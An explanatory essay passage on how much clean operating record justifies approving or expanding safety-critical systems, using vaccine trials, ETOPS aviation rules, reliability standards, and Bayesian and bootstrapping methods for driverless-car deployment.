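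There was a hint of this before approval. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the results of 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. At the placebo group's rate, about two cases would have been expected among the vaccinated infants, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. The manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine in August 1998.

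By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception. The CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimates that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance within a week of vaccination. The reports alone did not show an increase. But many cases go unreported, and small studies in California and Minnesota suggested a higher risk. The CDC recommended postponing further vaccinations. Larger investigations confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

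The CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* uses a central estimate of one in 7,000. At that rate, there would be an 81% chance of no extra cases among 1,500 vaccinated infants. Even among 10,054, there would be an average of only 1.4 extra cases, on top of those that occur without the vaccine.

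### Seventy thousand infants

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not carry the same risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which would enrol at least 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo. If the results were not clear enough, it would add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000.

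The vaccine had to pass two tests. An independent board monitored the cases throughout and could recommend stopping the trial if there were significantly more in the vaccine group. Six cases in that group and none on placebo would have been enough, since equal risks would produce that split only 1 time in 64. At the end, the 95% interval for the *relative risk*, the rate in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the placebo group, could not extend above 10.

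The limit was as high as ten times the normal risk because Merck could expect so few cases. Intussusception normally affects about 50 infants per 100,000 in a year, and the trial counted 102 days of follow-up per infant. For 60,000 infants, this gives 60,000 × (102/365) × 0.0005, or about eight cases. The result would pass if those eight cases were split evenly between the vaccine and placebo groups, but would fail if five were in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group.

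Merck's researchers simulated the trial 10,000 times for each level of risk. A vaccine with no added risk had a 94% chance of passing. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% or 91% chance of stopping the trial early, depending on which study of RotaShield they used. They did not adjust for repeated looks at the data, which was cautious because an extra false alarm would stop a safe vaccine, not approve a dangerous one.

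The trial eventually enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites. Within 42 days of a dose, there were six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group, and the confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.4 to 6.4. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) reports a trial of a second vaccine, Rotarix, in 63,225 infants, 31,673 of whom received the vaccine.

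Neither trial showed an increased risk, but monitoring after approval did. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers in several countries found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants who received either vaccine. At that rate, the about 34,000 infants in the vaccine group of RotaTeq's trial would have had between 0.3 and two extra cases on average. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* later combined trials with 200,594 infants and still found no significant link.

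Over RotaTeq's 102-day window, the normal rate is about 14 cases per 100,000 infants. By the formula used for canaries, a trial would need about 2.7 million infants in each group to have 80% power to detect an increase to 17 per 100,000. The actual trials had a good chance of detecting a risk as large as RotaShield's, as Merck had designed its trial to do, but the smaller risk could be detected only after millions of children had received the vaccine.

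Demanding more evidence also has a downside. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that new vaccines took eight more years of research to reach approval. The National Academies estimated that if RotaShield had stayed on the US market and about three million infants a year had received it, there would have been about 15 deaths a year, five or six of them from intussusception. Without the vaccine, there would have been about 30, all from rotavirus. These estimates are rough, with ranges of 6.5 to 24 and 20 to 40, but withdrawing the vaccine probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

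The CDC acted partly because people believed that rehydration could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. That reasoning is much weaker for poorer countries. Rotavirus was then killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide.

### Flying farther from an airport

If a twin-engine airliner loses one engine, it must reach an airport on the remaining one. Such aircraft once had to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport. In 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing some of them to fly farther under a programme called ETOPS (FAA, 2003).

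The FAA's *Appendix K* gives the service record needed to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. The worldwide fleet with the same combination of airframe and engine must have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours, with no more than 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the past 12 months.

An engine type can meet this requirement despite some shutdowns. At the limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, 250,000 engine-hours would produce 12.5 shutdowns on average. If all those hours fell within one year, an engine type with 12 shutdowns would pass, although its true rate could be up to 55% above the limit. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit, the FAA could allow no more than six shutdowns. With no shutdowns, the upper bound would be 0.012 per 1,000 hours, which is below even the limit of 0.02 that Defense Daily gives for flights up to 180 minutes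 from an airport.

The minimum exposure is therefore long enough to measure the rate of engine shutdowns. Losing both engines is more dangerous but far too rare to measure this way. If each engine shuts down 0.05 times per 1,000 hours and the two fail independently, one or the other shuts down about once in 10,000 flight-hours. The chance that the second also fails during a two-hour diversion is 2 × 0.00005, or one in 10,000, so the aircraft would lose both engines about once in 100 million flight-hours.

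Confirming that rate directly would take 300 million flight-hours without a double failure, but the minimum of 250,000 engine-hours is only 125,000 flight-hours on a twin-engine aircraft. For a three-hour diversion at the stricter limit of 0.02, the same calculation gives 0.00004 × 3 × 0.00002, or 2.4 double failures per billion flight-hours. The stricter limit more than offsets the longer diversion and brings the rate close to aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which the next section covers.

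The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on each. A later section covers this problem.

ETOPS evidence also comes from flights where failures are less dangerous. A shutdown 30 minutes from an airport provides much the same information about an engine as one over the middle of an ocean. An aircraft type normally needed at least a year of reliable 120-minute operation before it could move to 180 minutes (FAA, 2003). California's phase with a safety driver follows the same logic. After approval, a separate FAA rule requires the aircraft and engine manufacturers to give airlines the service information needed to keep the worldwide shutdown rate within the limit.

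### Hours for electronic parts

Makers of safety electronics can sometimes argue that a part is *proven in use*, meaning that its record in the field is good enough to rely on. IEC 61508, the general standard for such equipment, defines four levels of reliability. For functions that run continuously, the lowest level permits up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and the highest up to one per 100 million. By the rule of three, showing that a part meets these limits takes 300,000 hours without a failure for the lowest level and 300 million for the highest.

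The corresponding standard for cars, ISO 26262, requires a rate below one incident per billion hours in its strictest class, but at 70% confidence instead of 95%. Since −ln(0.3) is about 1.2, a part must run for about 1.2 billion hours without an incident to meet this requirement. If 3.3 million cars had the part and each drove for an hour a day, they would reach this total in a year. At 95% confidence, the requirement would be three billion hours.

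These figures are derived from a target failure rate, so they are much easier to defend than California's mileage. But only a mass-produced part is likely to meet the strictest ones, and the bound holds only if the manufacturer learns about nearly every failure.

### What a fixed minimum is good for

The table compares the highest event rate that could not be ruled out at 95% confidence after a period with no events with a rate that matters for the decision. The last column divides the first rate by the second. A figure above 1 means the period is too short to rule out the rate that matters, even if no events occur.

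| Exposure | Upper bound after a clean record | Rate that matters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, light vehicles: 50,000 miles | 1 per 17,000 miles | 1 death per 92 million miles (human drivers) | 5,500 |
| California, heavy vehicles: 500,000 miles | 1 per 170,000 miles | 1 death per 92 million miles (human drivers) | 550 |
| ICH: 1,500 patients | 1 in 500 | 1 in 7,000 (extra cases from RotaShield) | 14 |
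| RotaTeq trial: 34,000 vaccinated infants | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 100,000 (extra cases found later) | 1.5 to 9 |
| ISO 26262, strictest class: 1.2 billion hours | 1 per 400 million hours | 1 incident per billion hours | 2.5 |
| ETOPS, 120 minutes: 250,000 engine-hours | 1 per 83,000 engine-hours | 1 shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours | 0.24 |

The ratio is lowest where someone first chose an event and then set enough exposure to measure it. California's minimums mainly help find gross faults and give a company some operating experience. They cannot bound the death rate, and the DMV does not claim they can.

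Even so, there are good reasons to set a fixed minimum. A persuasive safety case can still be wrong, and a minimum ensures that reviewers have some real driving to compare it with. It also tells applicants what to plan for and prevents a rushed company from persuading the regulator to accept a few hundred miles. Kodiak's proposed alternative, case-by-case judgement, would lose some of this protection.

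The main objection is that the same amount of exposure can provide very different amounts of evidence. California asks companies to test throughout the area and conditions in which they plan to operate, but a vehicle could still encounter very few road closures or emergency scenes in 50,000 miles. Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles before its cars began entering construction zones, so a 50,000-mile minimum would not have revealed the problem. The requirement is also the same whether a company plans to launch ten vehicles or 10,000, although the larger fleet would be expected to cause more harm.

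A fixed minimum can also mislead the public, who may assume that any vehicle meeting it has been shown to be safe. ICH handles this better than California by stating which side effects its trials are too small to characterise. California could likewise publish the crash and death rates that 50,000 incident-free miles would not rule out. The DMV can still restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions after granting a permit, which provides a partial safeguard.

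The FAA can reduce its 250,000-hour minimum if a manufacturer has other compensating factors, such as experience on another aircraft, but a significant part of the record must still come from the new aircraft. In 1994, the FAA set conditions under which the Boeing 777 could receive 180-minute approval together with its basic certification, without the usual service record.

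## Can evidence from before launch shorten the wait?

Regulators approved the Boeing 777 for long routes without the usual service record, relying instead on evidence from before it entered service. They routinely do this for aviation's gravest risks, because the safety target for those risks is too strict to confirm by watching aircraft fly.

### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies the target to each *catastrophic failure condition*, a kind of failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. Each must have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed aircraft systems for roughly 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed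 that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and divided the allowance equally among them.

At a target rate of one failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). That chance implies that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in total. By the rule of three, confirming the target takes three billion hours without a failure, so 30 years of flying by the whole fleet would supply only a thirtieth of the evidence needed.

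Testing before launch is even slower. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examine two possible shortcuts, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to one experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years on average.

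The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing directly that the program is reliable enough.

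Faster testing can shorten the wait for systems that rarely receive inputs in service. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test ten a second, the 1.14 million years fall to 1.3 years. Flight controls need at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing them at that rate saves no time.

For complex systems, the FAA therefore lets manufacturers rely on *development assurance*, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying that the design meets them. It also rejects designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and it considers the safety record of aircraft built this way acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure probability but accepted evidence that could not establish it. Good practice probably reduces failures, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in *Validation of ultra-high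 dependability…* (2011) that after two decades there was still little hard evidence of how much.

### Even odds after a clean run

Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a system and treats every failure rate λ as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the assessor should weight each rate by the chance it gave of that clean run, which is e^(−λt). Scaling the weights so that they add up to one gives t × e^(−λt). The chance that the next s hours will also be clean is the average of e^(−λs) over all rates, using those weights:

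∫ t × e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one-half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An assessor would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more. The same weights also give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t, so this result and the rule of three are two ways of interpreting the same evidence.

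Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, since an assessor usually knows something about how engineers built the system. So they also ask what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system had a 50% chance of lasting another million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test added only four percentage points.

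The reason is a simple identity that holds for any prior:

chance of a clean future, given a clean test = prior chance that both are clean / prior chance that the test is clean

In the example, the assessor had given the system a 92% chance of passing the test, and 46/92 is one-half. A clean test can raise confidence substantially only if failure was a real possibility. Littlewood and Strigini slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the assessor must start out believing in a million-hour system. Someone who gave the system a 50% chance of passing the test could start at 25% and finish at 50%. But to finish at 50%, someone who started at 1% would need to have given the system a 98% chance of failing.

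### Updating on a few defensible beliefs

*Bayesian updating* is easiest to follow with odds. The assessor starts with the odds that a system is safe rather than unsafe. They then multiply those odds by the probability of the record if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. If the starting odds are 3 to 1 and a clean record is twice as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, a clean record raises them to 6 to 1.

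Real systems can have any failure rate, so a full analysis needs a prior probability for every rate. As with the contrast agent, the conclusion can depend mostly on the prior, even when the prior looks reasonable.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by having the assessor state only what the evidence can support. Many priors will fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's question about driverless cars. The claim is that the cars' death rate is no higher than p, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The assessor states a probability θ that the cars already meet an engineering goal ε, a death rate one hundredth of p. The assessor also states a lowest possible death rate, because even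 perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre.

If no one has died, the worst prior allows only two death rates. It puts probability θ on ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, because cars that barely miss the target are the hardest to expose by driving. After n miles without a death,

confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

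n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

With θ at 90%, n is ln(2.11)/0.0000000108, or about 69 million miles, compared with 275 million by the rule of three.

### How much of the answer is the prior?

The table applies the formula to other starting points. The last column gives the chance that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would complete the required distance without a death.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Clean miles needed | Chance that a fleet at the human rate passes |
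|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 80% | 144 million | 21% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

With a prior of 50%, the saving almost disappears. With a prior of 95%, the assessor needs no driving at all, because the prior already assumes the conclusion. The 69-million-mile case is close to this, because those miles only about double the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore pass nearly half the time.

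An overconfident prior therefore leaves the assessor overconfident even after many clean miles. If the assessor starts at 90% confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%, they will be 95% confident after 69 million clean miles, when they should be 68% confident.

The required mileage depends much less on the hundredfold goal than on the 90% confidence. If the assessor were 90% confident that the cars were ten times safer than human drivers, the requirement would rise to 76 million miles, and for cars twice as safe it would be 137 million. A company would do better to defend a modest improvement with high confidence than a large one with less. The more modest goal does limit later claims, because on these assumptions no amount of driving without a death can support a death rate below the goal.

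The method is also demanding after a death. By the same theorem, an assessor who starts at 90% confidence and then sees one death needs about 1.56 billion miles in total, while the classical bound for one event requires 435 million. The worst prior now puts the 90% on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one per million billion miles. Cars that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a death strongly suggests that these cars are less safe. If the lowest possible rate is instead one death per trillion miles, the requirement falls to about 920 million. The choice of this minimum hardly matters while the record is clean, but after a death it can change the requirement by hundreds of millions of miles.

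No single prior is cautious for every question. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst-case prior for the average death rate to calculate confidence in a limit makes the cars look safer than they should. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call this kind of caution "relative, not absolute". It covers uncertainty about the prior but not about the rest of the model. They cite earlier work in which small departures from independence between failures significantly affected the results.

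### Where could 90% confidence come from?

Engineers cannot trace each part of a driving system that learned its behaviour from data back to a requirement, as they can with the design of conventional software. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on a simpler backup instead, such as a subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers could verify such a backup by established methods.

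This is probably the best available source, but it covers only part of the risk. The backup has to detect that something is wrong, and it may have no sign of this when the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a backup's success depends on which failures the learned system produces, and these can change with every update.

A second source is the record of similar systems. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini use this formula to show how little confidence a short record supports. Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and here each success would be a type of car known to be far safer than human drivers. Showing from clean driving alone that a single type was ten times safer would take 2.75 billion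 miles, so the company would need far more road evidence about its earlier cars than it hopes to avoid collecting for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

Mathematical proofs can support a prior too, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. There is also no good record of how reliable such proofs are. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that no one was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

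Zhao and colleagues advise against basing a safety decision on a falling rate of takeovers by safety drivers, which companies might also offer as evidence. As a system improves, drivers may pay less attention and miss dangers they would once have caught, which lowers the rate without making the car safer. Even after a long improvement, the latest update could make the system worse. Zhao and colleagues would accept a forecast based on the trend as a source of prior confidence only after checking that its very confident predictions had generally come true, a check researchers have rarely made.

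More recent work has not settled the matter. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating performance separately for different driving situations. It objects that priors can be subjective and that the evidence behind them may be unrepresentative or correlated. It also considers a single probability model of a whole system impractical in many cases, especially when the system depends heavily on machine learning. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to cars that move to new conditions, but its worked example assumes 80% prior confidence without deriving it from data.

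### Is the method still worth using?

Zhao and colleagues accept much of this. They write that researchers still have to work out how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars, and that some targets will remain impractical to verify. But they argue that the method removes a different source of error, the optimism hidden in a prior chosen for mathematical convenience. It also forces a company to state its prior confidence as a number, which a regulator can then challenge.

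That defence seems right, provided the regulator challenges the number. A company that wants to launch has an incentive to choose 90% over 50%, because doing so cuts the requirement by about 200 million miles. A regulator could ask for the requirement at several levels of prior confidence, as in the table above, and make the company justify the level it chose.

The method is easier to use when the target is less strict. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If the limit is one failure per 1,000 miles and the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is ten times better, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, compared with 3,000 by the rule of three. If anyone disputes the prior, a developer can drive the extra 2,170 miles.

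Some engineers want to stop assigning probabilities to design faults because they think the numbers make it easy for people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it. They count it as a benefit when the calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence before launch. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

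Littlewood and Strigini's practical advice is to avoid needing extreme reliability from software. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety system. Where that is impossible, they suggest that society could openly accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life, as a political decision about risk. An early stage then needs enough evidence for the limited use it allows, and the next section works out how much use that is.

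## How much larger can the next stage be?

After m exposures with no event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is 3/m. If the next stage has N exposures, the expected number of events in it could be as high as

3N/m

A stage ten times as large as the clean record behind it could therefore bring up to 30 events on average. This limit is the same at any scale, whether a chatbot company goes from 1,000 clean conversations to 10,000 or from a billion to ten billion. Moving a new version from 1% of traffic to 10% for the same length of time is also a tenfold step. Moving it straight to 100% could bring up to 300 events on average.

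A team can solve the formula for N to choose the size of the stage. If it will accept at most one expected event, N can be up to m/3, and if it will accept at most a tenth of an event, N can be up to m/30. To have a 95% chance of no event even at the upper bound, 3N/m must be no more than 0.051, because e^(−0.051) is 0.95, so N can be only about m/58. The uniform prior in the previous section allows a larger stage, since its formula, t/(t + s), gives 95% when s is t/19.

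After a year of safe operation, a fleet could count on only another 6 or 19 safe days at the same size, depending on the calculation. Companies routinely expand much faster than that, so they must be relying on something besides the clean record.

A team can rely partly on its ability to stop a stage early. If a stage would bring 30 events in 30 days, the first would occur after about a day. A team that noticed it and halted the stage a day later would expect about two events in total instead of 30. As with canary releases, this works only for faults that the team can notice and reverse quickly.

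### From past use to a confidence horizon

Companies also rely on the confidence they had before the first stage. Bishop and colleagues work out how much expansion that confidence and a clean record can together justify, a process they call *confidence bootstrapping*. They use a form of conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of future use for which past use supports a required probability of no mishap.

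The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. A system without such a fault will never have a mishap in this model, which leaves out other causes such as a broken part or another driver's recklessness. With probability 1 − P the system has such a fault, and the assessor doesn't have to specify how often it would cause a mishap.

The method then assumes the failure rate that would make the clean record most misleading. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single rate. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because a very high rate would probably have caused a failure already and a very low one would cause little harm in the next stage.

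Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have completed its past use without a mishap. Its chance of completing k times as much use again is x^k, so after a clean record,

chance of no mishap = [P + (1 − P) × x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Suppose P is 92% and the next stage is five times as long as all past use. The formula gives 96.0% when x is 0.5, 97.0% when x is 0.9, and its lowest value, 95.2%, when x is 0.69. A team that requires a 95% chance of no mishap can therefore set k to 5. If P is 90%, the lowest value is 94.0%, which falls just short.

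In that worst case, a faulty system had a 69% chance of getting through its past use without a mishap, and it has an 84% chance of a mishap in the next stage. The clean record has raised the probability that the system is fault-free only from 92% to 94.3%.

The table gives the prior confidence needed for several horizons, as calculated by Bishop and colleagues. The second column applies to a fleet that grows at a steady rate, which the next part explains.

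| Horizon as a multiple of past use (k) | Horizon as a multiple of past calendar time, steadily growing fleet | Prior needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

A team with a prior of 50% can therefore still justify a next stage one-fifth as large as its record, more than ten times what the m/58 rule allows. But the size of the permitted stage is very sensitive to the prior. Raising the prior from 82% to 92% makes the stage five times as large. If a team claims 92% when its evidence justifies only 82%, and then runs the full permitted stage, the worst-case chance of a mishap is 11% instead of 5%.

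In the earlier example, ten small stages with a 1% risk each added up to a risk of nearly 10%, but here the total risk has a limit. If the 92% estimate that the system will never have a mishap is right, the chance of one across all the stages is at most 8%, however many there are.

Rushby and colleagues think this reasoning explains how aviation regulators manage to approve new aircraft. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million or more. The tests can't support a prediction over that many flights, but they can support one for the few aircraft delivered in the first six months. With a prior of 98%, 1,000 clean flights give a 99% chance of no failure in the next 5,000, enough for five aircraft making five flights a day for six months. Each stage that uses its whole horizon makes the record six times as long, so seven such stages would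 take it past the 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 series had made when they wrote. They presented this explanation as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

### Why a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster

A horizon of five times past use lasts five times as long as the record only if the fleet stays the same size. Suppose a factory delivers ten vehicles a month. After a year it has delivered 120, which have accumulated about 10 × 12²/2, or 720, vehicle-months because they arrived gradually. With k at 5, the horizon is another 3,600 vehicle-months. If deliveries stopped, the 120 vehicles would take 30 months to reach it. If deliveries continue, total use reaches 4,320 vehicle-months when 10 × t²/2 = 4,320, at about month 29.4, which is only 17.4 months after the first year ends.

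If a fleet grows by a constant number of units per year, its cumulative use rises with the square of time, so its horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times its history, whatever that number is. For k = 5, the horizon is √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the history.

If a fleet keeps doubling, its accumulated use also doubles each time, so reaching six times the present total takes about 2.6 doublings. If it doubles every six months, the horizon stays at about 15 months, however long the clean record becomes.

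The horizon shrinks most when a small pilot turns into series production. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot of five vehicles, of a type made for a restricted site such as a mine, that run for 24 months. They accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which supports 600 more, or ten years for the same five vehicles. At month 24, ten new vehicles a month begin to arrive, and the 600 vehicle-months now have to cover all of them:

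5t + 10 × t²/2 = 600

This gives t ≈ 10.5 months. The horizon shortens a little further, to about 10 months, because the fleet at first grows faster than its record. The horizon then lengthens again.

Bishop and colleagues show that the company can reduce this drop by raising production in two steps, with three vehicles a month in the first year and ten a month after that. The first year uses only 5 × 12 + 3 × 12²/2, or 276, of the 600 vehicle-months. The remaining 324 last almost another five months at the faster rate, so the horizon is about 17 months when production starts, and it never falls below 15.4. However, the company has only 41 vehicles at the end of the first year instead of 125.

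Later increases have the same effect. If a company doubles a steady production rate after five years, its horizon falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. Quadrupling the rate reduces it to 4.5. The horizon matters because it limits how long decision makers can take to collect more evidence and change course. A company that needs a year to investigate a problem and slow its factories shouldn't let the horizon fall to ten months.

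### Systems that are unlikely to be fault-free

All of this depends on a substantial chance that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think that is plausible for a self-driving crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where a simple, well-verified safety monitor might prevent accidents. They don't expect it of cars on public roads, which rely on machine learning and face situations too complex for a simple monitor to judge. Even expensive conventional software can have serious faults. They cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

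They therefore outline a version in which the assessor is confident only that the event rate is below some small bound. Suppose a team is 80% confident that its cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of completing a test period without an accident. If the accident rate in the good case were zero, the table would give k = 3. The rate isn't zero, but this makes little difference over a short period, because even at the bound, the chance of an accident in 100 car-months of 10,000 kilometres each is only 1%, as calculated in the first section.

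The team could then run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months support another 39, which is 4.3 months with nine cars.

The approximation stops working as the fleet grows, because the method keeps treating the bound as the true rate. At one accident per 100 million kilometres, the chance of no accident falls to 90% after 10.5 million kilometres, the distance that 88 such cars drive in a year. The method cannot justify a larger stage at 90% confidence, however long the clean record. In a more extreme example from Bishop and colleagues, a system with a bound of one failure in 1,000 uses would still be treated as failing at that rate after a billion uses without failure. They call such a prediction "neither useful nor credible".

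To expand further, the team has to lower the bound with other evidence, such as more simulation or formal checks of the software. Bishop and colleagues say that how far this can work still needs study. So the method can justify the first few dozen cars, but not a mass-market fleet by itself.

This approach also handles mishaps poorly. A single mishap proves that the system is not fault-free, so confidence in its future operation collapses. That is sensible in an early stage but not for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if it meets its target.

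### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of driverless cars, argued in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that bootstrapping from miles exposes road users to undue risk, as do arguments that rely on a system being "probably perfect". He also criticised releasing updates in phases on this basis, and proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead.

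Koopman was earlier more favourable to phased deployment. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) listed it among the promising approaches. *City Infrastructure for Safe Autonomy* (2017), from Edge Case Research, the company the two founded, described phased deployment as originally a bootstrapping strategy. But those stages differed in conditions as well as mileage. Cars would begin on closed roads, in good weather or with a safety operator, and move to harder conditions later. Those restrictions limit which hazards the cars can meet, whereas a cap on miles only makes the encounters less frequent.

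*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) explains why a clean record can be misleading. It imagines a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data, run ten billion simulated miles based on that data, and driven ten million miles of road tests. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being missing from the collected data. If there are 1,000 kinds of event this rare, about 370 will be missing, and the cars will meet one of those about every 270,000 miles. Not all of them will cause a crash, but the developer has no evidence about how the cars will handle them.

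Such events become more frequent as a fleet grows. A situation that one car meets every ten years will turn up about ten times a year in a fleet of 100 cars and twice a week in a fleet of 1,000. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman warns that a company may be able to explain away one-off embarrassments, but that they become continual incidents after the next tenfold increase. In The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, Koopman says a company can no longer ignore such problems once it has about 100 cars.

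A company that builds on the safety case treats each stage as a test of its reasons for thinking the cars are safe. Koopman and Wagner want the company to do as much testing as is practicable, follow established engineering standards, and show before any deployment that it expects the cars to be acceptably safe. The company then tracks *safety performance indicators*, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If one claim is that the cars recognise closed lanes, every failure to do so is evidence against it, even if nobody is hurt. The company has to find the cause and fix it without waiting for a crash. If near misses are 100 times as common as crashes, a stage with a one-in-ten chance of a crash would still produce about ten near misses.

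The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes a similar permit system with five stages and limits on fleet size, area, hours and weather. To advance, a company would have to meet standards for collisions, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency crews and how often staff must retrieve a stranded car.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a process of this kind. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), it added up the risks from hardware, software and operations, began with a small fleet, and compared the cars' performance with its predictions. After three million miles, it has "quite a high confidence" in them. That distance is enough to test predictions about common events but not about serious harm, since even showing an injury rate no higher than human drivers' takes 3.9 million miles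 with no injuries. Axios points out that the safety case also reflects the company's own methods.

The two sides agree on more than the objection suggests. Koopman and Wagner accept small pilots, provided the developer already expects them to be safe enough, and Bishop and colleagues cite this approach as one their own mathematics supports. Both approaches need good evidence from before launch. Koopman is right that this evidence can't come from miles driven. In the worked example, the clean record raised confidence by only about two percentage points. But the safety-case approach lacks a rule for how large the next stage may be. A company could satisfy all of Koopman and Wagner's conditions and still not know whether to put 50 or 500 cars on the road. The horizon and the 3N/m bound would give it a number, though one open to dispute.

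### The cost of waiting

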